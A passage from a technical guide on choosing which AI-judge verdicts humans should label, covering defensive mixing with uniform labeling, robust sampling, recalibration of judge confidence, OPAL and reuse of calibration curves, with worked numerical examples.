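Here π is the item's probability of being labeled under confidence-based labeling, and n_b is the label budget. Under uniform labeling, that probability is n_b / n, which is 500 / 10,000 = 5% in the running example. The mixing share, τ, runs from 0, where only confidence counts, to 1, where labeling is uniform. Both rules use the same number of labels on average, so every mixture stays within the budget.

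The uniform part is there to keep near-zero uncertainty estimates from greatly increasing the variance. In the mixture, no labeling probability can fall below τ × n_b / n. At τ = 0.5 this floor is 2.5%, so the largest possible weight is 40 and one label can move the estimate by at most about 0.4 points. In general, one label can move the estimate by at most 1 / (τ × n_b), so an evaluator can choose τ by deciding how large a change from one label is acceptable.

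The floor also helps with blind spots nobody knows about. For the 1,000 long proofs with 200 confident errors, τ = 0.5 raises each proof's labeling probability from 0.5% to 2.75%. People then label about 27 proofs instead of five and find five or six errors instead of one, each with a weight of 36. The chance of finding no errors drops from 37% to 0.4%.

Confidence intervals become more trustworthy for the same reason. For the judge that reported 99.9% confidence on 9,000 answers, setting τ = 0.5 lowers the weight of a confident error from 818 to 39, and people label 2.3 such errors on average instead of 0.11. The true standard error drops from 2.8 points to 0.8, and the coverage of a 90% interval rises from about 49% to about 88%.

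### Two guarantees

The mixture limits how bad the sampling term can get, whatever errors the judge makes. Write b for n_b / n, as before. The mixed probability is a sum of two parts, neither of which is negative, so it is at least as large as each part:

mixed π ≥ τ × b

mixed π ≥ (1 − τ) × π

Dividing the expected squared error, e², by the mixed probability and averaging over items turns these into limits on the sampling term:

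E[ e² / mixed π ] ≤ (1/τ) × E[e²] / b

E[ e² / mixed π ] ≤ (1/(1 − τ)) × E[ e² / π ]

The right-hand sides are uniform labeling's sampling term multiplied by 1/τ and the unmixed rule's sampling term multiplied by 1/(1 − τ). Halving a rule's budget doubles its sampling term, so at τ = 0.5, 500 labels from the mixture are worth at least 250 labels from the better of the two rules.

Mixing usually does much better than these limits. In the 10,000-answer example, where the judge was wrong on 5% of the answers it graded with 99% confidence, τ = 0.5 lowers the sampling term from 4.51 to 1.67. That is slightly below the 1.70 from uniform labeling and well below the guaranteed limit of 3.40.

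Because 1/π is convex, averaging two labeling probabilities gives a sampling term no higher than the average of the two sampling terms, and usually lower. This matters most when the two rules tie. If the judge in the example is calibrated, both rules have a sampling term of 0.98, and mixing them half and half lowers it to 0.47, within 1% of the best possible rule's. Mixing therefore corrects the linear rule's excessive preference for doubtful answers as well as guarding against confident errors.

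Mixing increases the sampling term when the judge's confidence separates its errors almost perfectly from its correct verdicts. In the earlier best case, where all 1,000 errors fell among 2,000 doubtful answers, a half mixture raises the sampling term from 0.4 to 0.67, because half of the labels go to answers chosen without regard to confidence. But one wrong verdict at a confidence of 0.9999 adds 2.0 to the sampling term of the unmixed rule and only 0.004 to that of the mixture.

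### How much of the rule should be uniform

The next table shows the number of uniform labels that 500 mixed labels are worth. The confidences are the same as in the 10,000-answer example, and only the judge's error rate on the 9,000 confident answers changes.

| Mixing share, τ | 1% wrong (calibrated) | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 189 | 146 |
| 0.1 | 660 | 259 | 201 |
| 0.25 | 856 | 360 | 283 |
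| 0.5 | 1,035 | 509 | 411 |
| 0.75 | 958 | 603 | 513 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

A small uniform share removes the worst outcomes, but an overconfident judge's labels are still worth far less than uniform ones. A share of 0.5 is close to ideal for the calibrated judge, roughly matches uniform labeling at a 5% error rate, and does worse than uniform labeling at 10%. A share of 0.75 beats uniform labeling in all three columns and is only slightly worse than the ideal share if the judge is calibrated. These numbers come from one arrangement of confidences, but they suggest that an evaluator who hasn't checked a judge's confidence should set the uniform share above 0.5.

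In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Puheng Li, Zrnic and Candès derive a fairly weak condition under which some mixture beats uniform labeling. For right-or-wrong verdicts and the linear rule, the judge's average stated uncertainty must be higher on its wrong verdicts than on all its verdicts. The judge in the example easily meets this condition, averaging 0.19 on wrong verdicts and 0.049 overall, although it failed the stricter harmonic-mean test for the unmixed rule.

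Even the small models that Yu and colleagues tested on pairs of passages pass this test, though Llama-3.2-3B passes so narrowly that the gain would be negligible. GPT-5.6 Terra's dice predictions would fail it if the four kinds of description were equally common, and the best mixture would then be uniform labeling alone.

If human labels from earlier data are available, Zrnic and Candès use them to tune τ. They try different values and keep the one that minimizes the sum of (Y − f)² / mixed π over the past items, which is the sampling term estimated from past errors. For the Pew survey, they tuned τ on the same data that had trained the predictor. Models usually make smaller errors on their training data, so this may understate the predictor's errors on new data.

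Rare confident errors are a bigger problem for tuning. Suppose an evaluator has 100 randomly chosen past labels for the judge that was 99.9% confident. About 90 of them are for confident answers, where the judge is wrong 1% of the time, so there is a 40% chance that the sample contains no confident errors. In that case, every error in the sum is on a doubtful answer, and the sum is smallest at τ = 0. The evaluator would then set τ to 0 and remove all the protection against confident errors.

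Zrnic and Candès let the user choose τ when there is no past data. They set it to 0.001 on census data and to 0.5 by default in the sequential setting.

In that setting, items arrive one at a time and the model can learn from each new label. The plan is to label at a steady rate, which means about 100 labels after 2,000 of the 10,000 answers. If people have already labeled 105 by then, the procedure sets the confidence-based probability to zero until the planned number catches up. Without uniform labeling, nobody could correct the judge's errors on the answers that arrive in the meantime, and the estimate would be biased. With τ = 0.5, each of those answers still has a 2.5% chance of being labeled.

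A half mixture doesn't ensure a gain over uniform labeling on real data either. In one test, Zrnic and Candès trained the Pew survey's predictor on only ten people's answers and used τ = 0.5. For the same precision on Biden's approval, retraining the predictor as labels came in took about 40% fewer labels than mixed labeling without retraining, and about 30% fewer than uniform labeling. This implies that, with the poor predictor, mixed labeling needed about 17% more labels than uniform labeling. Their figures for Trump's approval and for a census test with little training data imply about the same loss.

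When Sfyraki and Wang reran the Pew survey, they also tried other mixing shares, averaging only ten runs for each setting. Shares close to one tended to give the narrowest intervals. An overconfident model would produce this pattern, as the 10% column of the table shows, but so would a model whose uncertainty is only weakly related to its errors.

The square-root rule can also be mixed with uniform labeling. In the 10,000-answer example with 5% confident errors, a half mixture of the two has a sampling term of 1.40, which matches the best rule to two decimals. For the calibrated judge, the term is 0.53 instead of 0.47 with the square-root rule alone, a small increase in exchange for keeping the floor.

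### Defensive mixtures in importance sampling

The same idea is decades old in importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution, p, by drawing from another, q, that makes the important cases more likely. Each draw is weighted by p/q to correct for the difference, and the weights can be very large where q is small. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that making p one component of the sampling distribution bounds the weights. If a share α of the mixture is p, no weight can exceed 1/α. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) states this bound explicitly. Here, uniform labeling corresponds to p, confidence-based labeling to q, and τ to α.

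He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, recommend including such a component. The resulting defensive mixture can't have a variance much higher than that of sampling from p alone, but they warn that its variance may be much higher than that of the best distribution in the mixture. An ideal q can bring the variance to nearly zero, and adding even a little defensive sampling raises it greatly by comparison. They describe a correction, due to Owen and Zhou, that adjusts the estimate using the known sampling distributions. With the best adjustment, the variance is no higher than if the evaluator had used only the draws from the best component.

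The warning matters less when people label a judge's verdicts. The random choice of items to label adds almost no variance only if people are nearly certain to label every item the judge got wrong, which is impossible with 500 labels and 1,000 errors. Otherwise, the second guarantee keeps the loss modest.

*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) also addresses how much to mix when the sampling distribution is learned from data. It mixes the learned distribution with a fixed one, which gets a share δ. One of its error measures is the sum of two parts, one proportional to the learned distribution's error divided by δ and the other equal to δ/(1 − δ). Raising δ reduces the first part and increases the second. The δ that minimizes the sum is therefore smaller when the learned distribution is more accurate, but it is above zero whenever that distribution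 has any error.

### Choosing the mixture from early labels

In 2025, Puheng Li, Zrnic and Candès developed a method called robust sampling, which chooses the amount of mixing using labels collected at the start of the same evaluation. It begins with a path of labeling rules, indexed by a number ρ, that runs from the confidence-based rule at ρ = 0 to uniform labeling at ρ = 1. The expected number of labels is the same at every point on the path.

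The linear path is the mixture already described, with ρ in place of τ. The geometric path multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of averaging them:

π(ρ) ∝ π^(1 − ρ) × b^ρ

The evaluator then rescales the results to meet the budget. If one answer is 40 times as likely to be labeled as another under the confidence-based rule, it is about six times (√40) as likely halfway along the geometric path. If the path starts from the linear rule, its halfway point is exactly the square-root rule. This may be why the geometric path gave the largest effective sample size of the three paths compared on the Pew survey. The third path averages the square roots of the probabilities. The paper recommends the geometric path as a default.

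The geometric path, however, sets no minimum labeling probability. Suppose a judge reports 99.99% confidence on 9,000 answers and is wrong on 5% of them, with the other 1,000 answers as before. The sampling term is 6.6 halfway along the geometric path, compared with 1.9 halfway along the linear path and 1.7 for uniform labeling. An answer with zero stated uncertainty has a labeling probability of zero everywhere on the geometric path except at the uniform end. An evaluator using this path with JEV would first have to raise the stated uncertainty of JEV's fully confident verdicts above zero.

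Next, the evaluator collects a first batch of human labels, called the burn-in, and fits a model to predict the judge's squared error on each item. A longer burn-in gives a better error model, but burn-in labels count toward the budget, so fewer labels remain to allocate using the model. The evaluator can use past data instead of a burn-in, and can keep updating the model as labels come in.

The evaluator then tries a grid of ρ values along the path. For each value, they divide every item's predicted squared error by its labeling probability at that ρ and average the results. This average estimates the sampling term, and they choose the ρ that makes it smallest. On all the paths in the paper, the sampling term has a single minimum, so the search is easy. Grid steps of 0.1 and 0.01 gave almost the same effective sample size.

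### An allowance for a wrong error model

This search relies entirely on the error model. If the model fails to predict the judge's confident errors, the search barely penalizes tiny labeling probabilities for those answers. The problem is worst when the starting rule also comes from the error model, with π proportional to the predicted size of the error. That rule is the best possible one if the model is right, so the search always returns ρ = 0, which means no mixing.

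*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* therefore adds a worst-case allowance for wrong predictions. It assumes that each item's true squared error may differ from its prediction by an unknown amount, but that the square root of the sum of the squared differences is at most c. For each ρ, the method finds the differences within this limit that make the sampling term largest. It then picks the ρ for which this largest value is smallest.

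The worst case has a simple form. The most damaging differences are proportional to 1/π, and they raise the estimated sampling term by

(c / n) × √( sum over items of 1/π² )

This penalty depends on the labeling probabilities, not on the predicted errors, so a tiny probability adds a large penalty even where the model predicts no error. With c = 0, the search relies entirely on the error model. As c grows, the chosen rule approaches uniform labeling, which has the smallest penalty for a given budget.

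In the 10,000-answer example, suppose the error model repeats the judge's confidence, so it predicts a 1% error rate on the 9,000 confident answers when the true rate is 5%. Without an allowance, the search along the linear path gives ρ = 0.56, and the actual sampling term is 1.57. The model is off by 0.04 on each of the 9,000 answers, which corresponds to c = 0.04 × √9,000, or about 3.8. With that allowance, the search gives ρ = 0.80, and the sampling term falls to 1.40, the lowest possible. With an allowance ten times as large, it gives ρ = 0.96, and the sampling term is 1.55. All three sampling terms are lower than uniform labeling's 1.70, so in this case c doesn't have to be very accurate.

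An evaluator doesn't know the model's mistake, though, so the paper sets c by cross-validation, which checks different values on held-out parts of the labeled data. The paper also tries limiting the sum of the absolute differences, and making the allowance proportional to the predicted error, but the version above worked best. It acknowledges that the procedure is sensitive to the allowance, and that a poor choice can put the rule too close to uniform labeling or too far from it.

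### What the theorem promises

By the main theorem, the chosen rule gives an estimate whose variance in large samples is no higher than with confidence-based or uniform labeling, the two ends of the path. If the best point on the path is unique and lies strictly between the ends, the variance is lower than with either method. The estimate is also approximately normal in large samples, so the usual confidence interval applies.

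The theorem assumes that the chosen ρ converges to the best ρ as the number of items grows. A supporting result shows that this happens if the error model's predictions converge to the true expected squared errors, the best ρ is unique, and every labeling probability stays above a fixed positive minimum. On the geometric path, the last condition fails if the judge's stated uncertainty can be arbitrarily close to zero.

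These conditions protect less than the paper's claim of never doing worse than uniform labeling might suggest. The theorem covers error models that become accurate with enough data, but the allowance is meant to handle inaccurate ones. If c stays fixed as the number of items grows, the penalty shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/√n. But an error model that is always 4 points too low on confident answers needs an allowance that grows with √n. Evidence that robust sampling helps with a persistent error like this has to come from experiments.

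The simple mixture's guarantees hold for any number of items and any errors, but they allow it to be up to 1/τ times as bad as uniform labeling. Robust sampling is designed never to be worse than uniform labeling, but it needs a good error model or a well-chosen allowance to achieve that.

### Experiments with robust sampling

The researchers compared robust sampling with uniform labeling and with confidence-based labeling across a range of budgets. They measured effective sample size relative to uniform labeling, repeated each test 500 times, and used 90% intervals.

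On the Pew survey, the goal was to estimate Biden's approval rate, and a small neural network predicted each person's answer. The researchers first chose whom to label based on the network's own uncertainty and searched the geometric path without an allowance. They tested a network trained on little data and a better-trained one. Confidence-based labeling did well or badly depending on the network, while robust sampling did noticeably better than both uniform and confidence-based labeling.

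They then labeled according to the predicted size of the error, used an allowance, and varied the length of the burn-in. On the census data, they estimated the relationship between age and income among Californians, controlling for sex, and again based the labeling rule on predicted errors.

The other three tests used verdicts and stated confidence that Gligorić and colleagues had collected from GPT-4o for tasks on news articles, politeness and misinformation. The path to uniform labeling started from the linear rule.

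| Test | Confidence-based labeling compared with uniform | Robust sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pew survey, network trained on little data | Smaller effective sample size, with a much larger spread | Better than both |
| Pew survey, predicted errors, short burn-in | Much higher variance | Never worse than either |
| Pew survey, predicted errors, longer burn-in | Gradually overtakes uniform labeling | Never worse than either |
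| Census data | Depends heavily on the error model | Better than both |
| Three text tasks with GPT-4o | Often gives wide intervals | Essentially never worse than either, sometimes much better |

Coverage was close to the 90% target for all three methods, so they differed mainly in precision.

As expected, the chosen amount of mixing, ρ, was high after a short burn-in on both the Pew and census data, and it fell as the burn-in grew and the error model improved. The allowance that cross-validation chose on the Pew survey shrank too.

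An artificial test with 7,000 items and a budget of 1,400 labels used an error model that was wrong in a known way. The model predicted errors of 0.5 on items whose errors averaged 1, and of 2.5 on items whose errors averaged 2. Labeling by predicted error gave an effective sample size of 1,213, a loss of 13% compared with uniform labeling. Robust sampling gave 1,491, a gain of 6.5%. Restricting the allowance to the items whose errors the model underestimated raised this only to 1,495, so knowing where the model was wrong added little.

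The confidence-based rule in the GPT-4o tests had no uniform part, although Zrnic and Candès had already recommended one. The tests therefore show that robust sampling beats a rule without a uniform part, but not how much the search and the allowance add to a mixture fixed at half uniform labeling. An evaluator who can't run a burn-in might get most of the benefit from a fixed mixture. In the table of mixing shares, a share of 0.75 did well for judges with very different error rates, which suggests that this is possible.

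The text tasks are also easier for this method than grading a strong model's answers would be. GPT-4o disagreed with people on these annotation tasks often enough that a modest burn-in would contain many of its errors. When a judge is almost always right and almost always certain, the error model has very few errors to learn from. If the burn-in contains no confident errors, the model may predict no error on confident answers, and cross-validation on the same labels can't show that the allowance is too small.

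A minimum uniform share doesn't depend on having seen such an error. An evaluator could combine the two methods by searching only the part of the linear path where ρ is at least some minimum, such as 0.5. The early labels could then move the rule closer to uniform labeling, but they could never push ρ below that minimum.

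## Recalibrating confidence into an estimate of error

Mixing with uniform labeling limits the damage from a judge's overconfidence but doesn't measure how overconfident the judge is. An evaluator who has some human labels can measure this by counting how often the judge was wrong at each level of confidence. Recalibration turns those counts into estimated error rates, which the labeling rule uses in place of the judge's stated uncertainty.

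### From labels to labeling probabilities

In the 10,000-answer example, the judge is wrong on 5% of the 9,000 answers it graded with 99% confidence and on 40% of the 1,000 it graded with 60% confidence. Suppose the evaluator uses 200 of the 500 labels on a random sample of these answers. People will label about 180 answers graded with 99% confidence and find about nine judge errors, and about 20 graded with 60% confidence and find about eight.

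A binned fit groups the labeled answers by confidence and calculates the share of wrong verdicts in each group, which here gives 5% and 40%. But most judges report more than two levels of confidence, so narrow groups contain few labels and wide groups average over answers with different error rates.

A logistic fit, or Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve to all the labels. It converts each confidence to log-odds, log(C / (1 − C)), multiplies by one fitted number, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability. A curve through the two points in the example would also estimate the error rate at confidences where nobody has labeled anything, such as 1.3% at a confidence of 99.9% and 0.3% at 99.99%. These estimates rely on the pattern continuing. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that fits only the multiplier.

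Isotonic regression assumes only that the error rate never rises as confidence rises. Where the observed rates do rise, it averages them across neighboring confidence levels until they no longer do. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses isotonic regression to turn judges' scores into predicted human grades, optionally with response length as a second input.

The evaluator sets π proportional to the square root of the fitted error rate, regardless of the fitting method, because this minimizes the variance. With the true error rates of 5% and 40%, the sampling term is 1.40, compared with 1.70 for uniform labeling and 1.57 when π is proportional to the square root of the judge's stated uncertainty.

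A binned fit improves more on stated uncertainty when the judge's confidence is more extreme. If the judge reported 99.99% on the same 9,000 answers, the square root of its stated uncertainty would give a sampling term of 6.6. The binned fit would still give 1.40, because it uses confidence only to sort answers into groups.

The first 200 labels reduce the gain because they are uniform, and only the other 300 follow the fitted rule. Together, the 500 labels are worth about 565 uniform labels, compared with 608 if the evaluator had known the error rates from the start. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle the first batch similarly. They label all of the first 200 items, fit a logistic curve, and then average the estimates from the first and later items, giving more weight to whichever has the lower estimated variance.

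### How far off the fit can be

The fitted rates don't need to be very accurate. If the fit gives 2% for the confident answers when the true rate is 5%, the sampling term rises only from 1.40 to 1.45. If it gives 10%, the term is 1.43. The fit does worse than uniform labeling only when its rate for these answers falls below 0.625%, an eighth of the true rate.

This tolerance comes from the square root, which turns a fourfold mistake in an error rate into a twofold mistake in the relative labeling probability. As with stated uncertainty, misestimating the error rate by the same factor at every confidence level has no effect. With 180 labels, an observed rate of 5% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a fitted rate as low as 2% would already be unusual.

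If the judge is wrong on 1% of its confident answers, 180 labels will contain no errors about 16% of the time. A binned fit then gives all 9,000 answers an error rate and a labeling probability of zero, which makes the estimate biased.

A simple remedy is to add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct verdict to every group. A group with 180 labels and no errors then has a fitted error rate of 1/182, or 0.55%. If the fit on the doubtful answers is right, the sampling term is 0.48, compared with 0.47 for the best possible rule and 0.98 for uniform labeling. Even a pilot sample that misses every confident error can lead to a good labeling rule, provided that the sample is random and reasonably large and no fitted rate is zero.

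### Refitting as labels arrive

Gligorić and colleagues fit the error rates during the evaluation. Each labeled text provides the judge's stated confidence and the squared error of its verdict. They train XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the squared error from the confidence, and they set π proportional to the square root of the prediction. They refit the model periodically, for example after every 50 or 100 texts.

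Such a fit can use labels from earlier rounds without weighting them if the labeling probability π depends only on confidence. Texts with the same confidence then had the same chance of being labeled, so the labeled ones are a random sample of all texts at that confidence level.

The next table shows the results for GPT-4o with 500 human labels. Each figure is the change in effective sample size compared with human labels alone.

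| Quantity estimated | Refitted error model | Uniform labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Link between hedging and politeness | +30% | −17% |
| Link between words like "we" and politeness | +319% | −8% |
| Link between words like "proven" and a headline's stance on global warming | +103% | +14% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% |

The gain of 319% is weak evidence that confidence is useful, because in both politeness tasks the labeling probability also depended on how much a text's label could change the estimate. With GPT-3.5, a weaker judge, the gain for words like "we" was nearly the same, at 321%, which suggests that most of the gain came from accounting for each label's effect on the estimate.

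The two shares of articles are closest to a pass rate. With GPT-3.5, the gains for these shares were 17% and 23%, compared with 4% and 11% for uniform labeling. As with GPT-4o, part of each difference comes from power tuning, which sets how heavily the estimate relies on the judge's verdicts.

### A noise test that leaves out confident errors

Gligorić and colleagues also tested the effect of less informative confidence by adding random noise to GPT-4o's scores on the global-warming headlines, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. At the highest noise level, a score of 0.8 would become exactly 0 or 1 about 60% of the time. Average confidence no longer differed statistically significantly between verdicts that matched the human label and those that didn't.

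The gain hardly changed. With 500 labels it was 43% without noise and between 40% and 43% with it, while uniform labeling did 3% worse than human labels alone. With 1,150 labels, the gain fell from 28% to between 25% and 27%. (The main comparison gave 103% for the same task and 500 labels, so only the differences within the noise test are informative.)

The researchers credit power tuning for this stability. Their result also implies that the original confidence scores added only about two points, since the gain was 43% with them and 41% with nearly useless scores.

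The test is also mild because a refitted error model can detect random noise. The noise moves the scores of right and wrong verdicts alike, so every confidence level ends up with a similar mix of the two. The refitted model then predicts similar error rates at every level, and the rule moves toward uniform labeling.

Confident errors from a strong judge would be harder for a refitted model to detect, because they are rare and people would label few of them. A tougher test would use a judge that is rarely wrong and raise its confidence only on its wrong verdicts.

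Gligorić and colleagues take the result as a sign that their method is robust to poor confidence scores. Elsewhere they are more cautious, warning that poorly chosen labeling probabilities could produce "a higher mean squared error (MSE) than if uniform, non-adaptive sampling were used", and that the estimate could even be worse than one from human labels alone.

### OPAL: learning the curve from uncertainty to labeling probability

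A fitted error rate can be noisy, and the square-root rule passes that noise on to π. Ma and Candès designed OPAL to smooth out the noise. OPAL fits a smooth curve that converts each item's uncertainty score into a labeling probability. The curve is a spline, made of short polynomial pieces joined without jumps.

Like robust sampling, OPAL estimates the sampling term for each candidate rule. It then chooses the curve with the smallest estimate among those that fit the budget and keep every probability at or below 1. The problem is convex, so standard software can reliably find the best curve. The form of the curve also keeps every probability above zero, although it sets no fixed minimum.

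The smoothness partly replaces mixing with uniform labeling, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a mixing share. In a simulation, Ma and Candès looked for the best mixture of uniform labeling with each of OPAL and the linear rule. The median best mixture was 95% OPAL and 5% uniform, compared with 25% linear and 75% uniform for the linear rule. Finding these shares required a labeled pilot sample, and they caution that a small one may give shares that don't suit the final data.

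They then compared OPAL with uniform labeling and with a half-and-half mixture of uniform labeling and the linear rule. The test closest to AI judging used the global-warming headlines with the language model's stated confidence. They set aside 200 labels to fit an error model and gave its predictions to OPAL as uncertainty scores. Across budgets of 20% to 50% of the headlines, OPAL had the largest effective sample size. It beat the linear rule even when only the linear rule could refit after every 100 labels.

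OPAL also came first in three tests without an AI judge:

- On about 19,600 chest X-rays, its labels were worth nearly three times as many human labels used alone.
- On breast cancer images, where the classifier caught only 8 of 101 cases of the subtype, the linear rule's labels were worth about the same as human labels alone. OPAL's were worth more, particularly with larger budgets.
- On protein structures, its lead over the linear rule was smaller.

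These tests don't show how much the smooth curve adds. Without the smoothness requirement, OPAL's calculation would return the square-root rule, but the tests don't compare OPAL with that rule, though they do include the linear one. All four tests also estimate odds ratios, which compare two groups, so OPAL could gain by dividing the labels better between the groups, an advantage it wouldn't have when estimating a single pass rate.

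OPAL also depends on the error estimates it receives. In another simulation, when OPAL had the true uncertainties, about 2,000 labels were equivalent to 3,500 human labels used alone. When a poor model trained on 200 points estimated the uncertainties, the labels were equivalent to 2,750. OPAL still did better than the linear rule and uniform labeling, which both did worse than human labels alone with those estimates. But OPAL's smoothing can't correct an error that is the same across a whole region of the curve. In the 10,000-answer example, OPAL would get the same 1.57 as the square-root rule if it used the judge's stated confidence, and would need recalibrated error rates to reach 1.40.

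### Few labels where the judge is sure

Refitting works worst on the answers that matter most. For the judge that was 99.9% confident on 9,000 answers and wrong on 1% of them, 500 labels assigned by the linear rule would probably include none of those errors, so the fit would have no errors from which to estimate the 1% rate.

A first fit that underestimates the error rate can also go uncorrected. Suppose it puts the error rate on the confident answers at 0.01%. The square-root rule then assigns about 62 of the next 500 labels to those answers, and there is a better than even chance that these labels will reveal no errors and so appear to confirm the fit. The sampling term under this allocation is 1.39, compared with 0.98 for uniform labeling. If the evaluator starts with uniform labels instead, 450 of the first 500 fall on confident answers and should reveal four or five errors.

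Economists have studied the same difficulty in experiments that begin with a pilot. Researchers use the pilot to estimate how much outcomes vary in the treatment and control groups, then assign more people to the more variable group. This rule, called Neyman allocation, uses the same square root. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that after a small pilot it can give an estimate with higher variance than an even split would. This happens when the two groups are about equally variable, so there is little to gain from an uneven split, or when outcomes have heavy tails, so a small pilot estimates the variance poorly.

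Both conditions can hold for an AI judge. If its error rate is similar at every confidence, a fitted rule mostly adds noise to π. At a 1% error rate, 99 labels in 100 show no error and one shows a large error, which is an extreme case of a heavy tail. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) finds that plugging in noisy pilot estimates can make the variance very large even when outcomes are yes or no.

The human labels used in the fit can also be wrong. If reviewers mislabel 5% of answers at random and the judge is wrong on 1%, the two will disagree on about 5.9%. This disagreement rate is the right number for choosing π, but it is not the judge's error rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a correction for evaluators who know how often their reviewers err, assuming that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

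### Different error rates at the same confidence

Recalibration assigns one error rate to all answers with the same confidence. It can't tell which of them are wrong, even with unlimited labels.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,000 confident answers are long proofs, and that the judge is wrong on 20% of the proofs but on only about 3% of the other 8,000. The overall error rate is still 5%, so a perfect fit assigns 5% to every one of these answers, and the sampling term stays at 1.40. If the fit also accounted for whether an answer is a proof, the term would fall to 1.24, and 500 labels would be worth about 683 uniform ones instead of 608.

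Grouping loss is the part of a model's probability error that comes from differences in the chance of error among items with the same score. *Beyond calibration* (2022) measured it for image and language classifiers and found that errors still varied widely among items with the same score after recalibration. For the image classifier ConvNeXt, grouping loss was larger than calibration loss, the part that recalibration can remove.

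Afrin and Shihab give a short proof that a strictly increasing recalibration curve leaves the AUROC unchanged, because it keeps every pair of scores in the same order. Logistic and temperature scaling normally produce such curves, so they can correct how far apart the labeling probabilities are without changing the judge's order of answers from least to most doubtful.

If confidence is unrelated to errors, a good fit is nearly flat and the rule becomes uniform labeling, which does no harm. If the judge is more confident when it is wrong, as GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities were on one dataset, isotonic regression can only flatten the curve. A binned fit, or a logistic fit that allows a negative slope, can reverse the curve and assign more human labels to the confident answers.

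Adding inputs such as question type, answer length or the model that wrote the answer can help separate answers that have the same confidence. In Martinon and colleagues' tests on agent transcripts, application domain alone was a better guide than confidence. But each new input splits the labels into smaller groups. A uniform sample of 200 answers would include only 20 of the proofs, with about four errors among them.

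### Using a curve from another domain or model

An evaluator may reuse a curve from an earlier evaluation to save labels. In September 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested how well this works across domains, using the 13 judges and eight domains of 40 answers each from their comparison of Brier scores.

They split each domain's answers into a set of 24 and a set of 16. To test a transfer, they fitted a curve on the 24 answers from one domain and applied it to the 24 from another. They compared its performance there with that of a curve fitted on the second domain's other 16 answers. They repeated this for every judge and every ordered pair of domains, and again for eight of the judges with answers from a second model, for a total of 1,176 transfers.

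The next table covers the main 448 transfers, which used eight small open judges. It shows the average change in the Brier score (negative is better) and how often applying the curve gave a worse score than leaving the judge's probabilities unchanged.

| Curve | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Another domain | −0.05 | 34% |
| Isotonic | Another domain | −0.08 | 33% |
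| Temperature | Another domain | −0.15 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | −0.16 | 17% |
| Logistic | Same domain, 16 labels | −0.14 | 12% |
| Temperature | Same domain, 16 labels | −0.17 | 9% |

Calibrating on 16 labels from the target domain worked better than calibrating on 24 from a different one, so lack of data wasn't the only reason the transferred curves failed. Temperature scaling transferred best of the three methods, probably because it fits only one number, so there is less to get wrong.

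Transferred curves helped on average because these judges' own probabilities were so poor, and better judges had less to gain. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a transferred logistic curve made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers and slightly worse on average. It also worsened the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model, by 0.05. A logistic curve fitted on 16 labels from the right domain improved Sonnet's score by the same amount and never made it worse.

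An evaluator can't easily predict which transfers will fail. The difference in accuracy between the two domains was only weakly correlated with the harm from transfer (0.25, though the true value could plausibly be zero, and 0.09 for answers from the second model). Reweighting the old labels to resemble the new domain didn't help, because the questions in the two domains had little wording in common.

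No method can guarantee a good curve without labels from the new domain. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary domains that look identical until someone labels the answers, though 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Any method has to give the same estimate for both, so it is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

The audit is limited because models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters wrote the answers, automatic rules supplied most of the labels, and no people took part. It also tested the probabilities for more accuracy than a labeling rule needs. A curve that is wrong by a factor of two can still guide labeling well. If a curve gives 5% for the confident answers in the running example and the true rate for a new model is 10%, the sampling term is 2.46, compared with 2.42 for the best possible rule and 2.60 for uniform labeling.

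The serious mistake is to reuse a curve from a setting where the judge's confident verdicts were nearly always right. If the old curve gives an error rate of 0.1% for confident verdicts and the true rate is 5%, the sampling term is 2.73, compared with 1.70 for uniform labeling. This could happen when an evaluator fits the curve on a weak model's obvious mistakes and then applies it to a stronger model, because judges miss more of a stronger model's wrong answers.

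Angelopoulos and colleagues had more success with a smaller change of setting. They fitted a logistic curve and the other parameters of their labeling rule on comparisons between other chatbots, then used them to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. This improved on using the expensive rater alone by more than fitting everything on a first batch of 200 comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 did. But only the chatbots changed, while the kind of question and both raters stayed the same. The cheap rater had also trained on the other comparisons, and the expensive rater was an AI model. The full dataset had 57,000 comparisons, whereas each transferred curve in the audit was fitted to 24 answers.

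Evidence from another setting supports fitting on local labels. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) tried to predict the distribution of people's ratings on seven benchmarks with five-point scales. In preliminary tests, calibrating on another benchmark improved on the raw judge but fell well short of fitting on the benchmark itself. With only 100 local labels, a simple calibration method came close to its full-data result on all three benchmarks where the researchers tried this.

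*Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends checking an old calibration curve on every new model. People grade a small sample of the new model's answers, and the evaluator tests whether the human grades differ on average from the judge's calibrated scores. This check is incomplete for choosing which answers to label, because wrong passes and wrong fails can cancel out in an average. The evaluator should also compare the predicted and observed error rates among answers the judge graded confidently.

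A labeling rule that selects a share of answers uniformly at random supplies the labels for that comparison. With 500 labels and a mixing share of 0.5, the uniform selection alone puts about 225 labels on the 9,000 confident answers. If 5% of the confident answers are wrong, about 11 of those 225 would be wrong, enough to show that an old curve predicting a 0.1% error rate is inaccurate.

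## Adjusting the estimate after the labels are collected

An evaluator may not find out that the judge was overconfident until after people have labeled the answers. By then the labeling probabilities are fixed, and the weights have to match them. The evaluator can still use the same labels to compute the estimate in a different way, or buy more labels.

### Power tuning

Power tuning multiplies every judge verdict by a number λ, usually between 0 and 1:

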